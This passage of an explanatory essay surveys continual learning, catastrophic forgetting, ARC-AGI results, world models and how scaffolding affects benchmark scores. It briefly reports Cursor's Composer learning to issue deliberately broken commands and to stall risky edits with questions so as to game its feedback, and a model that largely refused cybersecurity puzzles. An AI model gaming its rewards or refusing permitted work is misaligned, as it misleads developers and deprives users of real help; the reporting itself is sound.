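The obvious remedy, to keep training the model on its corrections, can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new makes a network much worse at what it could do before. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks over 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, and large language models still have this problem.

A model with two weights is enough to show the cause. Suppose it estimates how many days a claim will take. It uses a general weight for every claim and adds a storm weight if a storm did the damage. Both weights are 1, which gives the right answer for storm claims:

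1 + 1 = 2 days

The office then starts to handle thefts, which take 3 days. These claims use only the general weight, so training on thefts alone raises it from 1 to 3. The theft estimate is now right, but the storm estimate has become

3 + 1 = 4 days

although nothing about storms has changed. Weights of 3 and −1 would have given the right answer for both kinds of claim, so the model had room for both skills. But training on thefts never adjusts the storm weight, because thefts don't use it. In a language model, billions of weights each contribute to many skills, so lessons in the office's letter style could damage the assistant's arithmetic.

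One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. In the toy model, training on storms and thefts together leads to 3 and −1. But the insurance office can't replay the old examples, because it doesn't have the developer's training data. *CLaaS* (2026) cites a workaround in which the model generates its own examples to replay.

Engineers can also freeze the old weights and put new learning in a separate module. The toy model could keep its weights of 1 and 1 and add a weight of 2 for thefts only. Both estimates would then be right, but the system would need a way to choose the module for each case, and a theft during a storm might need both. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common version of this approach, adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. Transformer compares it to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which can amend a recipe but would be a clumsy way to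 turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

Elastic weight consolidation, a selective update method summarised in *DYNA* (2026), penalises changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks. In the toy model, the penalty might stop the general weight at 2. The storm estimate would then be 3 days and the theft estimate 2 days, each wrong by one day. The penalty limits the damage to the old skill by limiting how much of the new one the model learns.

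### Two attempts to write new knowledge into the weights

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write its own study material. The method, SEAL, gives the model a passage and has it write a list of implications, called a self-edit. SEAL trains a copy of the model on that list, then asks the copy questions about the passage without showing it the text. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to write the kinds of self-edit that led to better answers.

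| What the model trained on | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own implications, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

Training on the bare passage taught the model almost nothing. Training on its own notes helped much more, and after practice its notes were about as useful as those from GPT-4.1, a far larger model. When the model learned 200 passages in a single training run, it scored 43.8% on questions about them. But when it learned passages one after another, its answers about earlier ones gradually got worse.

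Testing one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds. If the insurance assistant tried five self-edits for each of its twenty daily corrections, the tests would take about an hour a day, and longer for a larger model. A bigger difficulty is that SEAL's training needs questions with known answers about each passage, and the office staff won't write these for every correction. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions itself.

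In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught small models twenty invented facts, one at a time. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The models had to use each fact as well as repeat it, for instance by working out whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen.

When the training repeated each fact in two fixed formats, the model ended up answering 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly. A further test separated the effect of how the model learned a fact from that of how it learned the next ten.

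| Original fact taught by | Correct after ten repetitive lessons | Correct after ten varied lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How the model first learned a fact made no clear difference, but careless later training severely damaged what it had learned. At the insurance office, a badly prepared correction in the sixth month could undo good corrections from the first month. O'Neill and colleagues also tried a form of LoRA that keeps successive updates from overlapping, but it brought no clear improvement.

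The forgetting was not always complete. When a model trained by repetition now failed every question about a fact, the statement of that fact still retained a median of 69% of its original boost in probability. The weights still held a trace of the fact that the model could no longer use, so a better method might recover some of what seems lost.

These experiments used single H100 chips or machines with eight newer chips, and a stronger model to write the varied examples. That is a lot of equipment to teach a model twenty facts, and a note would have worked better. With the fact in its prompt, the original model answered 91% of questions correctly, although the marking was more lenient. Changing the weights is likely to be worthwhile only for knowledge that is hard to write down, such as a sense of which claims look suspicious, and neither experiment tested that.

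### Patel's argument that AGI needs this ability

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has made the best-known case that this obstacle is a serious one. The argument of Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, has four steps:

1. People are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice.
2. A deployed model does not improve in this way.
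3. Better instructions, summaries of past sessions and custom training do not make up for the lack.
4. Nobody has an obvious way to add such learning to large language models, so a solution within a few years is unlikely.

He concludes that AI will do many parts of jobs without being able to hold a job. If progress had stopped in June 2025, he would have expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear.

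The claim about people is convincing for jobs like editing Patel's videos, where editors spend months learning what his audience likes. It is weaker for work that a competent stranger can do from written instructions. Hardly anyone disputes that deployed models don't improve this way, so the argument depends mostly on whether anything else can replace such learning.

Patel compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by letter. One student tries once and fails, the teacher writes down what went wrong, and a new student reads the notes and tries to play, so no student ever learns. But playing the saxophone is a physical skill, and written instructions convey much more of office work. Patel's experience with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is better evidence. It often reversed improvements it had worked out with him, because the summary of their session had left out the reasons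 for them.

Patel doesn't think the problem is permanent. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, for any white-collar work. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, says he would not call a model AGI unless it could work through difficulties and get unstuck.

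*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes a dilemma that Patel added in December 2025. Laboratories pay for training environments that teach models to use web browsers and Excel. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. The dilemma is too simple, because even a fast learner is worth more if it already knows Excel, and a developer can train that skill once and copy it to every customer. The spending is a sign that models can't yet learn on the job, but it is weak evidence of how far away that ability is.

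### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that broad training plus learning within the context window may be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", even without this kind of learning. He described learning in context as a somewhat weaker and shorter-lived version of how people learn on the job. He was not certain that this combination would be enough, but thought there was a good chance of solving continual learning itself within a year or two.

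Amodei's main example was software. Programmers may need months to understand a large program, while a model can read the code in one session, and he said customers seldom complain that Claude hasn't spent a year at the company. Patel replied that code is unusual because it records so much of what a programmer needs to know. An insurance office's files show what it paid for each roof, but perhaps not why the manager distrusts a certain roofer.

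Amodei put a million tokens at days or weeks of human reading. At 250 words a minute, that many tokens, or about 800,000 words, would take

800,000 / (250 × 60) ≈ 53 hours

or about seven working days. Six months of full-time reading would come to roughly 19 million tokens. The assistant would not need all of it, but something has to select what matters, and Patel says that users already find models getting worse as contexts grow very long. Amodei considers longer contexts an engineering problem rather than a research problem.

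Some writers are more confident than Amodei. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, expects scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares notes and long contexts to the fixed wings of an aeroplane, which work without flapping. *When Memories Get Good* reports that newer models are better at ignoring stored notes that don't apply. The insurance assistant would then make fewer calls to clients who prefer letters.

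Experiments suggest that the answer depends on what has to be learned. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several methods as new subjects arrived, facts changed and agents gained experience. Compressing the context saved resources but hardly improved the ability to learn new tasks. Reinforcement learning during use adapted best to changed facts, but noisy scores disrupted it. These results are evidence against summaries as a complete substitute, but not against the much longer contexts that Amodei has in mind.

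### Calls for a different kind of learner

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the field was wrong to separate training from use. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that all learning is continual and that the adjective used to be unnecessary. He and Javed, his former student, have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulation of it, so an agent must constantly update its approximations. For example, no training set contains the price of roof repairs next spring.

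That is a good reason to update something, but not necessarily the weights, since a model with fixed weights can look up the price of a roof. The argument is stronger for skills and judgement, which an assistant can't look up. Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas from an algorithm called continual backprop. He and Javed are aiming for a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning on 20 watts of power, but that system is still a plan.

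Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, argue that current AI relies on people to direct its learning. Engineers choose the data, decide what to reward and rebuild the model when circumstances change. They propose combining learning from observation (System A) with learning from action (System B), and adding a controller (System M) that decides when to use each and which data to focus on. At the insurance office, System A might learn from old claims, System B might try out ways of wording a letter, and System M would determine whether a correction reflected the office's policy or one clerk's mood.

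Neither notes nor current fine-tuning methods supply that judgement, so their proposal addresses a real gap. But it is a roadmap, and no working system exists yet. As The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* explains, developing System M would mean running agents through millions of simulated lifetimes, which would take a lot of compute and faster simulators than researchers now have.

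### What had arrived by late 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. He did not specify a test, so someone defending the prediction could cite any improvement in memory as evidence that it came true. Patel was more cautious in a December 2025 post for his Dwarkesh Podcast. He expected laboratories to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but he expected human-level ability to take another five to ten years.

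The closest thing to learning on the job in wide use is probably Composer, a coding model from the company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a system that collects billions of tokens from users' sessions and turns users' reactions into scores. It then adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it, as often as every five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the system to March 2026. In a comparison between versions, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

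The feedback also taught Composer two bad habits. It learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded those examples. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it lost no points for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed both problems and changed the scoring. An insurance assistant might similarly learn to pass every difficult claim to a colleague.

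Composer does learn from use, but all its users share one model. If the insurance assistant worked this way, the office's corrections would be lost among everyone else's, and the next version might be slightly better at claims without having learned that the largest client likes a phone call. Cursor was only exploring versions for particular organisations. Google's Vertex AI lets customers add LoRA weights to its Gemini models, but someone has to start the training.

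Laboratory demonstrations have gone further in some respects. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports a November study in which a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own weights directly. Its best edit raised its score on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, and a session took a few hours on one chip. But the model submitted an edit in only three of eight sessions, smaller models made no edit or broke themselves, and nobody outside the team is known to have repeated the result. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.

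As of late November 2026, no widely used product was publicly known to update its weights over months in response to one customer's corrections. Unless that changes by the end of the year, Douglas's prediction will have failed if it means that an assistant must learn a job as a colleague would. Patel's more modest forecast looks about right.

### Signs that appear only over time

An ordinary test cannot detect this kind of learning because the model stays fixed throughout, and earlier questions have no effect on later answers. Suppose the insurance office tests two assistants on claims neither has seen before.

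| | Correct on the first day | Correct in the sixth month |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed assistant | 80% | 80% |
| Learning assistant | 70% | 90% |

If the office tested only at release, it would choose the wrong one. Testing only in the sixth month would not be enough either, because the claims might have become easier or the files more complete. The office also needs to compare the experienced copy with a fresh copy that has the same files, as in the imagined trial at the accounting firm. If the experienced copy's lead grows from month to month, that copy has learned something the files don't supply.

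Retention should be tested separately, using new examples of the work the assistant could do on its first day. If it has learned to write perfect letters to the largest client but now gets sums wrong, it has gained one skill and lost another.

The number of corrections an assistant needs also matters. A colleague usually needs to hear about the phone call only once, but O'Neill and colleagues used 24 examples per fact, and Composer needs large batches of sessions because users' reactions are so noisy. An office that makes twenty corrections a day can't supply billions of tokens. A good test would count how many corrections it takes to stop a mistake and check whether the assistant applies the lesson to similar cases, such as phoning before it sends an email.

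Weight updates in a product are stronger evidence than a demonstration, because customers contradict one another and nobody edits what they teach the model beforehand. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is the loss of its certification, since every safety review and test report refers to the old weights. Demonstrations can ignore this problem, but fear of it could keep learning out of products even after researchers know how to make it work.

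Two copies of the same assistant at different offices will also come to behave differently, so a safety test on one may be poor evidence about the other. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that harmless use could weaken a model's safeguards, or that somebody could weaken them on purpose. Testing every copy after every update is impractical, so they propose running copies through many simulated histories before release to see how they might change, and then monitoring the deployed copies to forecast their behavior.

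Watching how better fixed models perform at work would help show whether the lack of continual learning is binding. If a new model can match the experienced colleague within a week of reading the office's files, Patel is wrong about what work requires, even though nobody has solved continual learning. But if each new model starts out better than the last and the staff still take work back from it in the sixth month because it keeps repeating mistakes they have corrected, smarter models are not removing the obstacle.

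## Generalising to unfamiliar problems and modelling the physical world

An AI assistant would have less to learn on the job if it could cope with unfamiliar problems from the start. Critics doubt that current models can, but they often treat several different complaints as one. Suppose a removal firm asks a model to plan how to load its vans. The model may fail with a grand piano because its training contained nothing similar. It may need thousands of practice loads to learn what a new employee learns in three. Or it may not foresee that a wardrobe will topple when the van brakes, which would mean it lacks a good world model.

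A system can have one of these weaknesses without the others. For example, a chess program can predict exactly how each move will change the board but still need millions of games to learn to play well.

### Chollet's definition and his puzzles

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any amount of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the averaging over many tasks, his measure is roughly

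difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)

A task is more difficult for a system the more it differs from what the system has encountered before. If two systems master a task that is equally unfamiliar to both, but one uses 100 times as much knowledge and experience, that system scores a hundredth as much as the other.

To test this kind of intelligence, Chollet made a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, each "before" grid has three rows of three squares, with one grey square in each row. The "after" grid fills each row with a single colour that depends on where its grey square was, such as red for left, yellow for middle and green for right. The test grid has the grey squares in a new arrangement.

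Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help. The rules use only ideas small children have, such as counting and simple geometry. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle.

Developers scaled up pretrained language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best score rose from 20% to only about 34% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). Scores jumped when researchers let systems adapt to each puzzle, either by searching through possible solutions or by training briefly on the puzzle's own examples. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88%, at an estimated cost of $20,000 per puzzle.

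ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, uses the same format but combines several rules in a single puzzle. In one puzzle, the solver crops the grid to a frame, resizes the coloured shapes and fits each into the hole that matches it. The best models scored 3% in May 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's self-reported score was 95%.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% | – |
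| November 2025 | NVARC, winner of a public contest | 24% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 38% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with scaffolding from the company Poetiq | 54% | $31 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | over 90% | "negligible" |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's own figure | 95% | – |

The Opus result comes from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, and the GPT-5.6 result from Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

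Human performance on the ARC-AGI-2 test sets often appears as 100% because at least two people solved each puzzle. But individual testers solved only 66% of the test grids they attempted. The best models are now well ahead of a typical person on these puzzles.

### What the higher scores mean

When o3 cost $20,000 per puzzle to run, heavy computation looked like the main explanation for its success. Entries in the 2020 ARC contest had together solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by brute-force search through possible programs, though none scored above 20% alone. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems of similar accuracy differed in efficiency by more than a thousandfold.

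GPT-5.6 scores over 90% at a low cost per puzzle, so expensive search no longer explains the best scores. That cost excludes training, however, and under Chollet's definition everything a model has trained on counts as experience. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) therefore separate accuracy from efficiency in *ARC Prize 2025*. They thought the remaining gap in accuracy was mainly an engineering problem, but that closing the gap in efficiency would take new science.

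Developers may also have trained their models for the test, deliberately or not. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3, it sent the grids as plain numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", which matches ARC's colour code. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model's training data contained plenty of ARC material, but they can't measure how much it helped. Practice on the public puzzles will raise scores on the private ones if the two sets are similar enough.

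Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, checked whether models that solve a puzzle can use its rule in other ways. For the grey-square puzzle, a model would have to:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge which of five before-and-after pairs obey it
- invent a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from coloured rows to grey squares

On 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, five leading models gave the correct ordinary answer 63% to 89% of the time but passed all five checks on 21% to 58% of the puzzles. On 50 newly written puzzles, they passed all five checks on 1% to 8%.

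Some of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass every check, since a model with an 80% chance of passing each of five unrelated checks would pass all five only 33% of the time. The models also ran mostly at low reasoning effort, and the team did not measure how many people would pass all five checks. The results are therefore weak evidence of a gap between models and people, but better evidence that the ordinary score misses part of the skill. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest ordinary score of the five models, yet it passed all the checks on almost twice as many public puzzles as MiniMax M2.5, another of the five.

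*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different worry, that ARC-AGI may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The scores of some very narrow systems support this. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters, scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1 but cannot write a letter. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger got 13% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a program that contains no neural network.

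Failure on ARC-AGI is therefore more informative than success. A general reasoner should be able to solve such puzzles, but a system can solve them without being one. The rise to 95% shows that current models can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. It doesn't show how unfamiliar the rule can be or how much training the ability required.

### How many examples a learner needs

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped show the power of scale with AlexNet in 2012. He now thinks that scale alone is no longer enough. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him dividing recent history into an age of research until 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and then a return to research, "just with big computers". Because computers are already so large, he expects the next advances to depend on ideas about what to run on them.

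Sample efficiency is an obvious place to look for such an idea. The article's author learned to drive in Florida, which required 50 supervised hours. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At an average of 20 miles an hour, the real miles alone took 10 million hours, 200,000 times the author's 50.

That comparison leaves out everything the learner knew before the first lesson. A 16-year-old has been awake for about

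16 × 365 × 14 ≈ 82,000 hours

and has spent them watching things move, judging distances and riding in cars. If all of those hours count, Waymo's road experience is only about 120 times as large. Many of its miles also came after the cars could already drive, so they don't show how many it needed. And evolution gave the learner a visual system and a brain suited to learning, at the cost of hundreds of millions of years of trial and error that nobody can convert into hours.

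Evolution can't fully explain why people need less data than models to learn a skill. Humans didn't evolve to write software, yet a student can learn to program from a few textbooks and some practice, while a model is trained on a large share of all the code ever published. The usual reply is that pretraining takes the place of both evolution and childhood, so a fair comparison starts after it. A pretrained model can often learn a new format or an invented word from two or three examples in its context window, so by that measure it learns some things as quickly as a person. The dispute is partly about which training to count, and it matters most for skills that a model can't learn from a few such examples.

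Neural networks don't always need enormous datasets. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles in an hour and a half. It scored as well as the Tiny Recursive Model on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, another small system, trains only on the puzzle it is solving and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. Both systems learn one kind of puzzle from little data, but nobody has shown that their methods would work for law or accounting.

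For tasks with plenty of examples, poor sample efficiency only makes training expensive. It becomes an obstacle to AGI where examples are few, as with one firm's unwritten habits or a machine that breaks down once a decade. A large improvement in sample efficiency would also ease the shortage of training text and make it easier for models to learn on the job.

### LeCun's case for a different kind of prediction

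LeCun's argument against relying on ever larger language models runs roughly as follows:

1. To plan, a system must predict what its possible actions would lead to.
2. Text contains too little information about the world to teach a system to do this.
3. Predicting raw data, whether words or pixels, wastes effort on details that don't matter or that nobody could foresee.
4. Larger models that predict text will therefore remain poor planners.

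The need for prediction is hard to dispute. The claim about text has weakened, because developers now train their leading models on images, sound and video too. How far it holds also depends on what the system is planning. Text describes quite well what an accountant has to foresee, such as how an entry will change the books, but it contains little about how a wardrobe shifts in a van.

The claim about wasted effort applies better to video than to language, because a sentence like "The glass broke" already leaves out the path of every splinter. A model may also have to build a richer internal picture to predict words well. Transformer notes that today's models have formed complex representations of language for this purpose. In the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra wrote itself compact rules for how each game worked. Marcus, a longtime critic of pure deep learning, grants in *Hot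 take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that these are symbolic world models, though he says nobody knows how robust the ability is.

LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A leaf that may fall to the left or to the right with equal chance shows the difference. Give a pixel the value 1 if the leaf lands on it and 0 if it doesn't. A model that must predict the pixel, and whose penalty is the square of its error, expects to lose

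0.5 × (1 − g)² + 0.5 × g²

if it predicts g. The best prediction is g = 0.5, so the model draws half a leaf in each place, a picture that will never occur. Many video generators avoid the blur by picking one possible future, but they still have to draw every vein of the leaf.

A JEPA system turns each video frame into a short list of numbers and learns to predict the next list. For a falling leaf, the list might record only that the leaf ends up on the ground, which the system can predict without knowing which way it will fall. Training has to prevent the system from giving every frame the same list, which would make its predictions perfect but useless. Once the system can also predict how an action changes the list, it can compare several actions in advance and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

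The evidence for this design is encouraging but limited. A robot running V-JEPA 2, which Meta built on LeCun's idea, followed commands to move objects it had never seen. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, aims to extend this kind of planning well beyond robotics, but according to Transformer, such planning so far works only for fairly short and specific tasks.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. The system did useful work outside a laboratory, but it still failed in one of every 25 attempts at a repetitive job in a place designed for machines.

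Tests of physical understanding have given mixed results. In 2025, models did little better than chance on IntPhys 2, a Meta test of whether they can tell if the events in a video are physically possible. On MindCube, which tests memory for spatial layouts, Khoja and Hiscott report a rise from 39% for GPT-4o to 60% for GPT-5, still below the human average. Both sets of results predate the 2026 models, so they are a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

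### Poor eyesight or poor reasoning

A model may fail a visual test because it reasoned badly or because it misread the picture. Researchers can tell which by presenting the problem in a different form while keeping its logic the same. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual IQ test, when given a written description of each puzzle instead of the picture. With the description, the models beat most people.

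Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*. A model described each picture in a puzzle separately, so that the descriptions could not reveal the rule connecting the pictures. A model then solved the puzzle using both the pictures and the descriptions. On Mini-ARC, a simplified set of ARC puzzles, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 8% to 20%.

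On ACRE, a test of cause and effect, an older model, LLaVA-1.5, scored 22% without descriptions of the pictures, 34.5% with its own descriptions and 82.5% with descriptions by GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 93% from the pictures alone. Most of the gap between the two models therefore came from how accurately they recognised what was in the pictures.

The team also read the models' reasoning on 50 Mini-ARC puzzles and assigned each failure to the earliest mistake.

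| Result | Pictures only | Pictures with descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 6 | 13 |
| Misread a picture | 39 | 24 |
| Reasoned badly | 5 | 13 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that perception is the main problem. But the descriptions removed 15 misreadings and yielded only seven more solutions, while reasoning failures rose by eight. Correcting perception mostly exposed problems with reasoning. Both models are old, so the proportions may be quite different today.

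On the official ARC tests, models receive the grids as lists of numbers, so misread pictures can't explain their failures. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) found that simply showing models the grids as images lowered their scores. But lists of numbers may cause a similar difficulty, and people also find the puzzles much harder in that form. Khoja and Hiscott describe an engineer who enlarged ARC puzzles without changing their logic, and the models' scores fell sharply. If each square becomes a block of four, for example, a grid of 100 numbers becomes one of 400, a change that a person looking at the grid would hardly notice. A model that finds the rule on the small grid but loses it on the large one is having more trouble reading or keeping track of the input than understanding the rule.

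The same method would help with IntPhys 2. Suppose a video shows a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out, and a model classifies this as normal. A researcher could describe the scene in words and ask the model again whether it is normal. If the model now says no, it can apply the physics but failed to detect the event in the video. LeCun could fairly reply that the person who wrote the description did the difficult part, because a robot has to pick out the ball for itself.

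### Results that should change minds

Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This standard is demanding and changes as models improve, but it can be met. The new puzzles by Beger and colleagues could be such tasks if a proper human study found that most people pass all five checks.

LeCun's view would be seriously weakened if a model trained mainly to predict words and pixels matched people on tests like IntPhys 2 and reliably planned unfamiliar physical chores. It would be strongly supported if a JEPA system beat such a model at planning after training on the same data with the same compute. Sutskever's claim is harder to test, because almost any advance involves some research. The clearest evidence against it would be a model that needed far fewer examples than its predecessor even though its developer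 had changed only its size.

Khoja and Hiscott wrote in 2025 that they would not be surprised if ordinary engineering brought large gains on IntPhys 2. If the newest models still score near chance on it while improving at almost everything else, that view will look wrong, and the lack of a world model will look more like an obstacle that scaling doesn't remove.

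## Whether the limit lies in the model or in its scaffolding

A model that fails at an unfamiliar problem may still have the ability to solve it. Suppose it works out the rules of a game by the tenth move, and its scaffolding, the software around it, then deletes that reasoning. It will play the two-hundredth move badly, and an observer may conclude that it can't generalise. Scaffolding that kept the reasoning would fix this failure without any further training.

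### One agent, one task

Suppose a museum asks an agent why last year's ticket sales don't match its bank deposits. The model only produces text, so the scaffolding has to do everything else.

The software puts the museum's request into the context window, along with a list of tools for opening files, running programs and submitting the final answer. The model generates a request to open the March sales file, and the software adds the file's contents to the window. If a reply contains no tool request, software such as the UK AI Security Institute's adds a standard instruction to continue.

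In the April file, the model finds that the till recorded refunds twice and saves this in a notes file. Sixty files later, the context window is nearly full. Simple software would now delete the oldest material, including the museum's explanation of its ticket types. Better software has the model summarise its work so far, then replaces the old material with the summary. Engineers call this compaction.

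The model then writes a program to add up the corrected figures, and the program crashes. The software returns the error message, and the model tries again. Before accepting the final answer, the software can check whether the corrected sales equal the deposits. Everything the agent has learned about the museum is in its notes and summaries.

### Missing abilities and hidden ones

Researchers can test whether a model lacks an ability or merely fails to show it by changing the scaffolding and leaving the weights alone. The UK AI Security Institute found several abilities that were hidden, or at least untested, when it examined the logs of 6,390 attempts by nine models at cybersecurity puzzles. In about 30% of one model's attempts, the log ran to some 800 messages, and nearly all of the model's own messages were refusals, which it even entered through the tool for submitting answers. Its score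 was therefore a poor measure of its skill at cybersecurity. Other models gave up partway and asked the user for help, which a better prompt might have prevented.

Success after a change in scaffolding can also mislead, because the new scaffolding may contain the answer. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC puzzles, has released a harness that scores 100% on the public games of its newest test by replaying moves that people made. Giving the model a calculator, which every office worker has, is different from giving it a strategy for the task, because the strategy adds the intelligence of the engineer who wrote it.

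### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

In each game of that test, ARC-AGI-3, the model receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares. It can press one of a few keys or click on a square, but nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level is easy, and later levels combine the rules the player has learned.

The test has 135 games. Anyone can play 25 of them. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 hidden and uses half of those to test commercial models. The hidden games are harder and have mostly different rules. Ten members of the public tried each game, and according to *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

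The score depends on how many actions a model needs. If the median person who finishes a level takes 10 actions and a model takes 20, the model scores

(10 / 20)² = 25%

for that level. Later levels count for more. A total of 60% therefore doesn't mean that the model finished 60% of the games.

When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In September it tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of results on the same day. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface. It shows the model its earlier visible replies but discards the private reasoning behind them, and it deletes the oldest moves when the record gets too long. To remember a rule, the model has to write it into its reply. The Provider Adapter uses the model developer's own context-management features, which keep the private reasoning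 from one move to the next and compact old material instead of deleting it.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
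| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best results for the two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When both use the same setting, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The Adapter was also cheaper, costing about $17,000 at maximum effort, against $26,000 for the Standard harness.

### What the gap shows

Astra can clearly work out these games. The Adapter contains no strategies for them, and with it Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. With the Standard harness, Astra kept losing part of its own work. That would also explain why extra reasoning helped so much more with that harness, since the model had to rediscover what it had lost.

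OpenAI had noticed the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. With those two settings, it also produced a sixth as much text.

But the harness doesn't explain most of Astra's success. Sol had the same two features and still scored only 38.3%, on easier games than the ones on which Astra scored almost perfectly. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games and Astra scored 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the publicity compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, and so also credited the new model with the effect of the new harness.

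OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which harness gives the fairer test. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the same settings as its products, because it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. The company benefits from this choice, but the argument is reasonable. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It does not claim Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

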